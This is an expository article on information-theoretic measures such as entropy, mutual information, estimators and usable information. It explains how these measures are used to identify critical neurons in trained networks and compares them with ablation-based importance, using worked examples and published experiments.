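# Information-theoretic explanations of neural network predictions, and how they compare with critical neurons

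## Entropy, mutual information and what they can say about a prediction

A neural network is a function built from many simple units, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "cat". Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The neuron's output for a given input is its activation. In a network that classifies inputs, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest logit.

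A neural network's weights come from training, not from a programmer, so nobody knows in advance what a given activation stands for. One way to explain a prediction is to measure how much information the activations carry about the output, using the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to study communication. Another is to identify a small set of critical neurons on which the prediction depends. The two approaches overlap because some researchers define critical neurons by the information they hold, while others define them by how the output changes when they are removed. The main question in comparing the approaches is whether the neurons that carry information about a prediction also produce it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call information measures highly useful for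 quantifying what a network encodes, but caution that they do not directly establish causal mechanisms. This limitation follows from how the measures are defined.

### The basic quantities

Let $Y$ be the output variable, meaning whatever the information is about, and let $T$ be the activation of one neuron. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

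Because the logarithm is base 2, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. A neuron with the same activation for every input also has zero entropy, so it cannot carry information about anything. But a neuron with high entropy is not necessarily informative about the class. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) point out in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that an activation may vary a great deal because it follows an input feature unrelated to the class.

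Mutual information removes that defect. It is the entropy of the output variable minus the entropy that remains, on average, once the activation is known:

$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T)$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric, meaning the activation carries as much information about the class as the class does about the activation. It therefore cannot measure cause and effect, which has a direction.

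The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ is zero only if the two agree. Mutual information is the special case in which $P$ describes how often each activation and each class occur together, and $Q$ describes how often they would if they were independent.

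Conditional mutual information is what one variable adds about another once a third is known. For two neurons with activations $T_1$ and $T_2$, the second adds

$$I(T_2;Y \mid T_1) = H(Y \mid T_1) - H(Y \mid T_1, T_2)$$

If the second neuron is an exact copy of the first, this is zero, however informative each of them is alone.

All the quantities so far are averages. Pointwise mutual information is the contribution of one particular pair of values:

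$$i(t;y) = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid t)}{p(y)} = \log_2 \frac{p(t \mid y)}{p(t)}$$

Pointwise mutual information is positive when the activation $t$ makes the value $y$ more probable and negative when it makes $y$ less probable. The mutual information is its average over all pairs of $t$ and $y$, weighted by how often each pair occurs.

### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities in these formulas come from the choice of input. In ordinary use, a trained classifier has fixed weights and always produces the same activations for the same picture. If the picture is chosen at random from some collection, then its true label and the network's activations and logits are random variables.

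Amjad and colleagues estimate these probabilities by counting. They record a neuron's activation for each of a set of labelled pictures not used in training, then sort the activations into a few bins, only two in their main results. For neurons with the common ReLU function, which outputs zero whenever the weighted sum is negative, the two bins amount to "silent" and "firing". The joint probability of a class and a bin is the fraction of pictures that fall into both. *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for finding interpretable neurons, also uses a sample. It scores each neuron by the mutual information between its activations and a list of yes-or-no labels for a concept, normalized to lie between 0 and 1. A permutation test then checks whether the score exceeds what unrelated activations and labels would produce by chance. Counting gets much harder with finely graded activations or large groups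 of neurons.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and a neuron fires on 80% of the cats and 20% of the dogs. Without observing the neuron, the class has an entropy of 1 bit. If the neuron fires, the picture is a cat with probability 0.8, and if it doesn't fire, the picture is a dog with the same probability. The remaining entropy is 0.722 bits in both cases, so the neuron carries 0.278 bits of information about the class.

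| Picture | Neuron | Share of all pictures | Pointwise information about the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | fires | 40% | +0.68 bits |
| Cat | silent | 10% | −1.32 bits |
| Dog | fires | 10% | −1.32 bits |
| Dog | silent | 40% | +0.68 bits |

A second neuron with the same firing rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first neuron's within each class, would also carry 0.278 bits about the class on its own. It would add only 0.182 bits to what the first neuron provides, because their information partly overlaps.

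The result depends on the collection of inputs as well as on the network. If the mix changes to 90% cats and 10% dogs, the same neuron in the same network carries only 0.105 bits about the class. There is less uncertainty to remove, since a guess of "cat" is now right nine times in ten. Any claim about how many bits a neuron carries must therefore specify the set of inputs.

### An average does not explain a single prediction

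The average of 0.278 bits is not the value for any single picture in the table. For a cat picture, the pointwise value is +0.68 bits if the neuron fires and −1.32 bits if it stays silent. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information*, call the positive case informative and the negative one "misinformative", because an observer who knew only that the neuron was silent would move toward "dog" and be wrong. The average can never be negative, so it doesn't show these cases. Finn and Lizier also note that early writers on the subject, including Robert Fano, used "mutual information" for the pointwise quantity and "average mutual information" for the average.

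Mutual information therefore doesn't directly explain why a network labelled a particular photograph a cat. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) makes the same distinction between information-theoretic quantities, which suit analysing a whole network, and explanation methods that work one sample at a time. Researchers have found several ways around this limitation.

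One way to apply mutual information to a particular prediction is to restrict the inputs to a single class. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) collects inputs of the predicted class and looks for the neurons that hold the most information within that collection. Its motivating example is a pair of pictures that an image classifier labels "goldfish", one of a single fish and one of a shoal, where Vu and colleagues suspect that the network arrives at the label in different ways. The result is still an average, but over a much narrower set of inputs. Among cat pictures, the true label never varies, so its entropy is zero and no neuron can carry information about it. *NeuCEPT* uses the logit of the class instead, which does vary between cat pictures. But the restricted measure only captures variation within the class, so a neuron that fires at the same strength on every cat picture and never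 on dog pictures scores zero, even if it is the main reason the network outputs "cat".

Pointwise values measure information for a single prediction instead of an average over many. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with $\mathcal{V}$-Usable Information* (2021) defines a pointwise version of usable information, which is the information that a stated class of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract. For an input $x$ with label $y$, it is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor from the class assigns to $y$ given $x$, minus the same logarithm for a predictor given an empty input. A set of activations could take the place of $x$. As in Shannon's theory, the value for one case can be negative although the average cannot, and it changes if the case is treated as a draw from a different distribution. In the collection with 90% cats, for example, the value for firing on a cat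 picture is only +0.11 bits instead of +0.68.

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) train a selector that picks a fixed number of features, such as words or pixels, from each input. They maximize the mutual information between the selected features and the model's response over the whole population of inputs. They prove that the best selector chooses, for each input separately, the features that leave the model's response least surprising on average, so the population-wide objective splits into one problem per input.

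Another way is to fit a separate noise mask to each input. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, mix noise into the activations of one layer and adjust its strength, place by place, until as little as possible of the original signal gets through while the network still gives the target class a high score. They start from the fact that mutual information is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, one for each input:

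$$I(R;Z) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[D\big(P(Z \mid R)\,\|\,P(Z)\big)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the layer's original activations and $Z$ is the noisy ones. For a single picture, the method evaluates the term inside the average, using a Gaussian in place of the true $P(Z)$. The result, in bits, measures how much of the layer's signal passes through the noise. The class affects this result only through the requirement that its score stay high. Other pictures also affect it, because the mean and variance of the noise come from activations across a set of pictures.

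### Information about what

The cat-and-dog neuron carries 0.278 bits about the true label. This measures how well its activation separates the classes in the data. It depends on how often the neuron fires on real cats and real dogs, and not on anything that happens later in the network. If every outgoing weight of the neuron were set to zero, the neuron could no longer affect any prediction, but it would still carry 0.278 bits about the true label.

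Suppose now that the network predicts "cat" exactly when this neuron fires. The neuron then carries a full 1 bit about the predicted class but still only 0.278 bits about the label, because the network is wrong on a fifth of the pictures. Mutual information with the predicted class or the logit describes the model, including its errors. The choice between these two also matters, because a neuron that raises the cat logit from 9 to 12 on pictures that the network would label "cat" anyway may carry information about the logit and none about the prediction.

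Papers measure information about different variables, though similar formulas can make the measures look alike. Amjad and colleagues measure information about the true label, and Vu and colleagues about a logit. Chen and colleagues draw the response variable from the model's output probabilities, so their method needs no labels. They contrast this with ordinary feature selection, which ranks features over a labelled data set. In *ConceptTracer* the variable is a concept label, which need not be an output of the network. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a framework for comparing explanation methods, derives two of these measures mathematically for networks that predict a number instead of a class. Scoring a set of input features by how it accounts for the real response leads to mutual information with that response, while scoring it against the model's output leads to mutual information with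 the output. Both results assume that the quantities follow Gaussian distributions.

Measuring mutual information with the model's output instead of the true label brings the measurement closer to the prediction, but it does not prove that the neuron contributed to that prediction. If the rest of the network classifies every picture correctly, the predicted class equals the true label, so the neuron with zero outgoing weights carries the same 0.278 bits about the prediction as about the label. This happens because the neuron and the output both depend on the picture.

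### Layers as a chain

In a plain feedforward network, each layer receives its input only from the layer before. The layers therefore form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends on the past only through the step just before it:

$$Y \to X \to h_1 \to h_2 \to \dots \to \hat{Y}$$

Here $Y$ is the true label, $X$ the input, $h_1$ and $h_2$ the activations of whole layers, and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted output. Given the activations of one layer, the conditional mutual information between earlier and later layers is zero. Connections that skip a layer break the chain unless the values they carry are counted as part of that layer.

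The data processing inequality follows: processing a signal cannot add information about where it came from. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, apply it to the true label:

$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;h_1) \ge I(Y;h_2) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;\hat{Y})$$

If cats and dogs are equally common and every picture clearly identifies the animal, the pictures carry 1 bit of information about the label. If a network is right on 80% of cats and 80% of dogs, its predicted class carries only 0.278 bits about the label. The network lost the other 0.722 bits between the picture and the prediction, and later layers cannot recover information that an earlier layer has lost.

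In a deterministic network, the activations of any whole layer determine the model's own predicted class, leaving no uncertainty about it. Mutual information with the prediction is therefore the same for every layer and cannot show that one layer is more important than another. For continuous outputs, *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* describes the standard objection that the mutual information between a deterministic network's input and output is typically either constant or infinite. The only thing left to investigate is how the information is distributed among the neurons within a layer.

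The inequality does not constrain single neurons. For example, two neurons' activations can each be unrelated to the class even though the class is "cat" exactly when one of them fires and the other does not. Each neuron then carries 0 bits alone, and the pair carries 1 bit. A neuron in the next layer that fires in just those cases carries the whole bit by itself. The total information about the label has not increased between layers, but a method that scores neurons one by one would give all the credit to the later neuron and none to the two that feed it.

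A neuron is critical by information, the sense Vu and colleagues mean, if it belongs to a small set of neurons that together hold the information about the output. It is critical by removal if ablating a small set that includes it strongly changes the output. Ablation replaces the neurons' activations with zero, their mean or noise, and Barez and colleagues give this as the test for whether a component is necessary to a behaviour.

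## Why information is hard to measure inside a trained network

To use information to decide whether a set of neurons is critical, a researcher has to measure how much information the set holds. This was easy for the cat-and-dog neuron, because the neuron had two states and the class had two values. But most activations are continuous, and a trained network usually computes them from its input without randomness. The exact mutual information is then often infinite or the same for every layer, so the finite, varying values in published plots come partly from the estimation method.

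### Infinite information about the input

Suppose an activation is a continuous one-to-one function of the input, and its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can divide that range into $B$ equal bins and record only which bin each activation falls in. The input determines the bin, so the mutual information between the input and the bin is the entropy of the bin, $\log_2 B$ bits. Two bins give 1 bit and 1,024 bins give 10 bits. For continuous variables, mutual information is defined as the least upper bound over all such divisions. Since $\log_2 B$ grows without limit as $B$ increases, the mutual information between the input and the activation is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) contains a similar general proof that uses ever finer divisions into cells of equal probability.

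A finite sample hides the problem because it limits the entropy estimate. With 10,000 images, a binned estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 10{,}000$, or 13.3 bits, and it reaches that limit when each image falls in its own bin.

| Number of bins | Exact information | Typical estimate from 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1.0 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 9.9 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 13.3 bits |

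*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) reports this ceiling in a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Even with only two bins per neuron, the estimate for every layer stayed near 13.3 bits throughout training. One of those layers has 128 neurons and therefore $2^{128}$ possible patterns of bins, so two images almost never produce the same pattern.

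Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that if a layer's neurons use a smooth, strictly increasing function such as tanh or the sigmoid, the layer's information about a continuous input is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The proof also covers leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Ordinary ReLU is an exception because it sets all negative values to zero, so a layer's activations may take only a finite number of values.

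### Constant information about the label

The information a layer carries about the true label is finite, because it cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is 3.32 bits for ten equally common classes. But almost every layer appears to carry all 3.32 bits. If each image in a data set produces its own activation pattern, then each pattern occurs with exactly one label, so the pattern fully determines the label. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, points out that this holds for almost all weight matrices when the data set itself serves as the distribution of inputs. An untrained network with random weights therefore appears to carry as much information about the label as a trained one.

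Shuffling the labels would not lower the score. Each pattern would still occur with only one label, so the calculation would still give 3.32 bits, although the activations would have no real connection to the labels. Coarser bins reduce this effect because more images then share a pattern. Geiger considers estimates of label information reasonable if the bins are a suitable size and the data set is large enough. These conditions are much easier to meet for one neuron than for a layer.

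The information can again be infinite if the output variable is a logit, which is continuous and determined exactly by the activations of the last hidden layer. A single neuron usually has finite information about the logit because other neurons also affect it. But a group with enough neurons to determine the logit exactly has infinite information about it, so exact values can't rank such groups.

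Estimates can also break the data processing inequality, the rule that later layers cannot gain information about the label. For example, if cats and dogs are equally common and a layer's activation is 0.1 for cats and 0.2 for dogs, the exact information is 1 bit. With bins of width 1, both values fall into the same bin, so the estimate is zero. If the next layer multiplies the activation by ten, the values become 1 and 2, which fall into different bins, and the estimate rises to 1 bit, although the exact information has not changed. Geiger notes that changing the scale of the activations has the same effect as changing the bin size.

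### What binning turned out to measure

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby used binned estimates to track information in a small tanh network during training. They reported a short phase in which the layers gained information about the label and a long "compression" phase in which they lost information about the input. They attributed the network's success on new data to the compression.

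Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. Saxe and colleagues replicated the findings with full-batch gradient descent, which doesn't have this randomness. They also found that a network can discard information irrelevant to its task while its total information about the input keeps rising. They concluded that the claims do not hold in general and reflect the assumptions needed to get a finite value for mutual information.

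Goldfeld and colleagues then explained why the curves fell. In a deterministic tanh network with a fixed data set, the exact information the activations carry about the input is constant, so only the estimate could have fallen. It fell because training pushed the activations for images of the same class closer together, so more of them landed in the same bin.

A single tanh neuron with four possible inputs and a little random noise shows how information can rise and then fall as a weight grows. Three inputs belong to one class and the fourth to the other. When the weight is zero, all four activations are the same, so the neuron carries no information about the input. As the weight grows, the activations spread out. If the inputs are equally common and the noise is small enough to tell all four apart, the neuron carries 2 bits. Further growth pushes the first class's three activations to the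 lower limit of tanh, where they merge. The neuron then distinguishes only the two classes, and the information drops to 0.81 bits.

They then trained a larger noisy tanh network with and without a constraint that keeps the weights from pushing neurons to their limits. The unconstrained network showed compression and reached 97% test accuracy, while the constrained one showed almost no compression and reached 98%. This result counts against compression as the cause of good performance. In a review of the published experiments, Geiger found the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one.

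A binned value is still a useful measure of how well activations separate at a stated resolution. The two-bin scores of Amjad, Liu and Geiger, for example, measure how much knowing whether a neuron is silent or firing helps to identify the class. These scores are finite, but they describe only the binned activation, so a neuron that encodes the class in how strongly it fires would get too low a score.

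### Adding noise

Noise makes information finite by blurring the fine differences between activations. If an activation follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added, its information about the input is

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Noise of 0.1 gives 3.3 bits and noise of 0.01 gives 6.6 bits. The result depends on the noise level just as it depends on the bin width, so a value in bits means little unless the noise level is also given.

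It also matters whether the noise is part of the network or only part of the measurement. Goldfeld and colleagues add noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use, so later layers receive the noisy activations and the data processing inequality holds. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, stresses that the noise must be intrinsic to the system. On MNIST, the deterministic network and the network with noise of 0.05 each made about 50 errors on the validation images. Noise of 0.2 raised the count to 86, and noise of 0.5 to about 2,200.

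Adding noise only for the measurement leaves the trained network unchanged, but the result then describes a noisy copy of its activations. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) describes how to compute an upper bound on that result by fitting a probability model to the noisy activations. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) cautions that, for continuous inputs, a measurement made with additive noise still reflects the geometry of the activations, as one made with binning does. Schulz and colleagues also add noise to a trained network, but they use it to find the activations that a prediction needs.

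Even when the amount of information is finite, estimating it can take many samples. For one small network, the theoretical guarantee for Goldfeld and colleagues' estimator would have required 4 billion samples to keep the error to about 10% of the plotted range. They found that 4 million were enough in practice, since more samples did not change the result.

### Estimating from neighbours and with neural networks

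Nearest-neighbour estimators need neither bins nor added noise. For each sample, the common KSG version finds the distance to the $k$-th closest sample in the joint space of both variables, then counts the samples within that distance in each variable alone. Low counts indicate strong dependence. The method is accurate and takes little compute in low dimensions, but distances become uninformative in high dimensions. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) put the usual limit for traditional estimators at about ten dimensions in total. They argue that if each variable's range is ten times the size of the finest detail in the distribution, ten dimensions require far more than $10^{10}$ samples.

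Neural estimators train a second network, called a critic, to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. For an activation $t$ and an output $y$, the critic returns a score $c(t,y)$. MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, adjusts the critic to maximize the right-hand side of

$$I(T;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(t,y)}[c(t,y)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{p(t)p(y)}\left[e^{c(t,y)}\right]$$

The first average covers pairs that occurred together, and the second covers pairs matched at random. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, which means it equals the mutual information for the best possible critic and is lower for any other. That guarantee applies to exact averages, but with a limited sample, the critic can memorize the pairs and push the estimate far above the true value. The second average is also unstable, because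 a few very high scores can dominate it.

A related estimator, InfoNCE, trains the critic to pick out each sample's true partner from a batch. It is more stable, but its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, so a batch of 128 gives at most 7 bits even if the true value is higher.

When the output variable is a class label, any classifier that reads the activations gives a simpler lower bound, which is the entropy of the label minus the classifier's average surprise. The surprise on each example is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class. A classifier with lower average surprise gives a tighter bound.

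### How the estimators perform in tests

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared nearest-neighbour, neural and diffusion-based estimators. Diffusion-based estimators use generative models trained to remove noise. To get realistic data with known mutual information, they paired images that share a class but are otherwise independent. The mutual information between the two images is then the entropy of the class, 2.3 nats (3.32 bits) for ten balanced classes. One test used raw MNIST images, and another used 16 features that a trained network had extracted from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

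| Estimator | Error on raw MNIST images (nats) | Error on 16 CIFAR-10 features (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| KSG | ran out of time | 0.00 |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| InfoNCE | ran out of time | 0.01 |
| MINDE-C (diffusion) | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| MINDE-J (diffusion) | numerically unstable | 6.50 |

The two columns come from different data sets, one of digits and one of photographs, but that difference does not fully explain the contrast. On uncompressed CIFAR-10 images, the neural estimators failed completely. With 512 extracted features instead of 16, MINE's error was still only 0.02 nats, while KSG did not finish within the time limit and both diffusion estimators became unstable. No estimator was best in every test. The diffusion estimators worked best with large amounts of information in many dimensions, but they needed the most data.

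Part of the difficulty is that mutual information itself is hard to estimate. Foresti and colleagues argue that an estimator that assumes nothing about the distribution needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the mutual information. Their example, as above, is a uniform variable sorted into $n$ equal bins, where $N$ samples can reveal at most $\log N$. Rounding can also cause large errors. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share 6.56 nats, but if a computer rounds the correlation up to 1, the computed value becomes infinite.

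Abdelaleem and colleagues offer a procedure that shows when a neural estimate deserves trust:

1. Train the critic on most of the data and follow its estimate on held-out data. Stop where the held-out estimate peaks, and take the training estimate at that point.
2. Increase the number of dimensions in which the critic summarizes each variable until the estimate stops rising.
3. Split the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and repeat the estimate on every part.
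4. Plot the estimates against the number of parts. If they form a straight line, extend it to zero parts, which stands for unlimited data. If they form a curve, report that the estimation failed.

In their main test, Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables from only ten underlying dimensions, with 4 bits of shared information. The procedure recovered almost exactly 4 bits from 256 samples. For pairs of noisy MNIST images with the same digit, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, against a true value of 3.32. Accuracy depended on the number of underlying dimensions. When the 4 bits were spread over 100 dimensions, the procedure recovered only part of them even with about 100,000 samples, and with 500 dimensions the estimate was worse still. A class label is a favourable case because a few dimensions can separate ten classes. Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge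 that a straight line does not guarantee a correct answer if the critic is too limited or its training is unstable.

Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, show that estimates made from a real network's activations can change greatly between runs. They used a MINE-type critic to test whether ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, loses information about interactions among three or four mutations faster than about simpler effects. The first run gave a contrast of −0.107, which suggested that it does. A second run with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017, and different ways of pairing the samples for evaluation changed the sign. For one combination of layer and mutations, the two runs gave −0.064 and +0.623. When the calculation was repeated on two machines with different graphics processors, each machine reproduced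 a different one of these two values.

Estimates of information can agree across repeated runs and still be inaccurate. Two of three alternative estimators gave stable results across random seeds on ESM-2. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then tested estimators on artificial signals with a known amount of information, in 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions to match two other protein models. The estimates were stable and ranked the signals correctly, but they were much too low. A critic given the true direction of the signal, and so only one dimension of input, recovered 98.7% and 93.3% of the information.

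### Usable information

Even a perfect estimate of mutual information would not show how easily the classes can be separated, because mutual information does not change when a one-to-one function rearranges the activations, however complicated the rearrangement. Amjad and Geiger give an example of two networks whose outputs both carry all the information about a two-class label. Mutual information is the same for both, even though a single threshold separates the classes in one and the other needs a more elaborate rule.

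*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from a similar case, an intercepted message in code. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it is worthless to a reader who cannot break the code. The theory replaces the ideal observer of Shannon's definition with a chosen class of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$. In the form given by Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the activations $T$ is the average surprise of the best predictor in the class:

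$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[T](Y)\right]$$

Here $f[T](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct output. Usable information is the reduction in surprise compared with the best predictor that receives no activations, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T)$$

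The arrow is needed because this quantity, unlike mutual information, is not symmetric. A linear predictor may easily predict the class from the activations but not the activations from the class. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information.

Usable information can grow from layer to layer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a text increases the information a limited reader can use, although it adds no information in Shannon's sense. A network layer can do the same. In the earlier example, two neurons reveal the class only together, because the class is "cat" when exactly one of them fires. The best linear predictor can only assign each class a probability of one half, so it can use none of the pair's 1 bit of information about the class. If a neuron in the next layer fires exactly when the class is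 "cat", a linear predictor can use the whole bit.

The measure is also practical to estimate. A researcher trains a predictor on some images and computes its average surprisal on others. Shuffling the labels produces a misleading result when activation patterns are counted exactly, but it gives the predictor no advantage on new images. The estimate tends to be too low if the predictor overfits or if training stops before reaching the best predictor in the class.

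However, the result depends on the chosen predictors. In the two-neuron example, a small nonlinear network would find the full bit in the first layer, where a linear predictor finds nothing, so the choice of predictor changes where the information about the class first appears. Similarly, Almudévar and Ortega point out that when comparing networks, activations that differ for a restricted predictor may be equivalent for a more flexible one. Linear predictors are a natural choice for the last hidden layer, because the network computes the logits there as weighted sums. After an earlier layer, the rest of the network is nonlinear, so a linear predictor may miss information that the network later uses.

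## Scoring single neurons by entropy and by information about the class

Most of these measurement problems disappear when a researcher scores neurons one at a time and records only whether each is silent or firing. Two states and ten classes give only twenty probabilities to estimate, so 10,000 labelled pictures are ample. Amjad and colleagues used this setting to test whether the neurons with the most information about the true label are also the ones whose removal most harms the network's performance.

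### How the three scores differ

They compared the entropy of a neuron's state, $H(T)$, its mutual information with the true label, $I(T;Y)$, and its Kullback–Leibler selectivity. Selectivity measures how differently the neuron behaves on its most distinctive class:

$$\max_y D\big(P_{T \mid Y=y}\,\|\,P_T\big)$$

For each class $y$, the divergence compares how often the neuron fires on pictures of that class with how often it fires on all pictures. Selectivity is the largest of these divergences, while mutual information is their average, weighted by how common each class is. Selectivity is therefore never lower than mutual information, and both are zero for the same neurons.

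The scores can rank the same neurons very differently. The table gives them in bits for ten equally common classes.

| Neuron | Entropy | Mutual information | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on every picture of one class and no others | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| Fires on every picture of five classes and no others | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fires on 80% of one class and 10% of each other class | 0.66 | 0.16 | 1.38 |
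| Fires on half the pictures of every class | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The useless neuron in the last row has the same entropy as the five-class neuron, which splits the classes perfectly in half. The five-class neuron has the highest mutual information, because an even split removes the most uncertainty, but its selectivity is lower than even that of the unreliable one-class detector. Mutual information and selectivity differ more as classes are added. With 1,000 classes, a perfect one-class detector has only 0.011 bits of mutual information but a selectivity of 9.97.

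Selectivity also has a weakness, because the maximum does not show which class produced it. If one class is very easy to recognize, every neuron in a layer might get its score from that class. Keeping only the most selective neurons could then leave a network that recognizes that class and confuses all the others. Amjad and colleagues suggest keeping the full list of divergences, one per class, so that the chosen neurons cover every class.

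### Removing neurons in order of their scores

Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The networks for CIFAR-10 had four hidden layers, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. Some networks used ReLU, and others used the sigmoid function, which keeps every activation between 0 and 1.

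They also varied the regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its training data. Some networks had no regularization, some had an $L_2$ penalty on large weights, and some had dropout, which turns off random neurons during training. Others combined dropout with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard mean and variance. Each result is an average over 50 networks with different random starting weights, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

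The experiment then had three steps:

1. Score every neuron on a fifth of the training pictures, held back for this purpose. A sigmoid neuron counts as firing above 0.5. Finer bins made little difference to the results.
2. Rank the neurons and set their activations to zero one after another, starting from either the lowest or the highest score.
3. Measure the classification error on the test pictures as the removals accumulate, and compare it with the error after removals in random order.

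If a score tracks importance, removing the lowest-scoring neurons first should do less damage than random removal, and removing the highest-scoring ones first should do more. Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively because large networks usually have more neurons than they need, so losing a single one often has almost no effect, whatever its score.

In ReLU networks trained on MNIST, ranking all the neurons together and removing those with the least mutual information first did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was small with the $L_2$ penalty and large with dropout. Ranking by entropy also did worse than random removal. Removing the least selective neurons first did slightly less damage than random removal, but not on FashionMNIST or in sigmoid networks.

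The result reversed when they ranked the neurons within each layer separately. In ReLU networks without batch normalization, removing the least informative neurons of a layer generally did less damage than random removal, and removing the most informative ones did more. In the second hidden layer of the FashionMNIST network, removing the 50 lowest-ranked of the 100 neurons had almost no effect. Selectivity was less reliable there, since removing the least selective neurons did more damage than random removal.

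The clearest separation came from the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, where about 70 of the 250 neurons had scores above zero. The network could not classify at all without those 70, but worked as well as before when the other 180 were removed. However, those 180 seem to have been always inactive, so setting them to zero would change nothing. Ranking neurons that are all active would be a harder test of a score.

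### Why the result reverses across layers

Scores generally rise with depth. Neurons in the first hidden layer respond to general features that many classes share, so each carries little information about the label. The second layer combines these features into ones more specific to a class. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) describes a related pattern in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses: in the deepest layers, information about the true label is concentrated in the most highly connected neurons.

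Deeper layers also tolerate more damage, probably because several of their neurons carry the same information. A ranking of the whole network therefore places the first layer's neurons at the bottom, although the network depends on them most. With dropout, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information with the class than any neuron in the second layer. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons first eliminated almost the whole first layer, which left the second layer with almost nothing to combine.

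This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose that two first-layer neurons carry 0.1 and 0.3 bits, and that removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points, respectively. Two second-layer neurons carry 0.5 and 0.7 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more informative neuron matters more within each layer, but the two most informative neurons overall matter least.

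The paradox helps to explain an earlier and much-discussed finding. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activation on its strongest class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation on all the others. The index is 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class. The five-class neuron in the table would score 0.38, so the index, like Kullback–Leibler selectivity, is too low for neurons that separate groups of classes.

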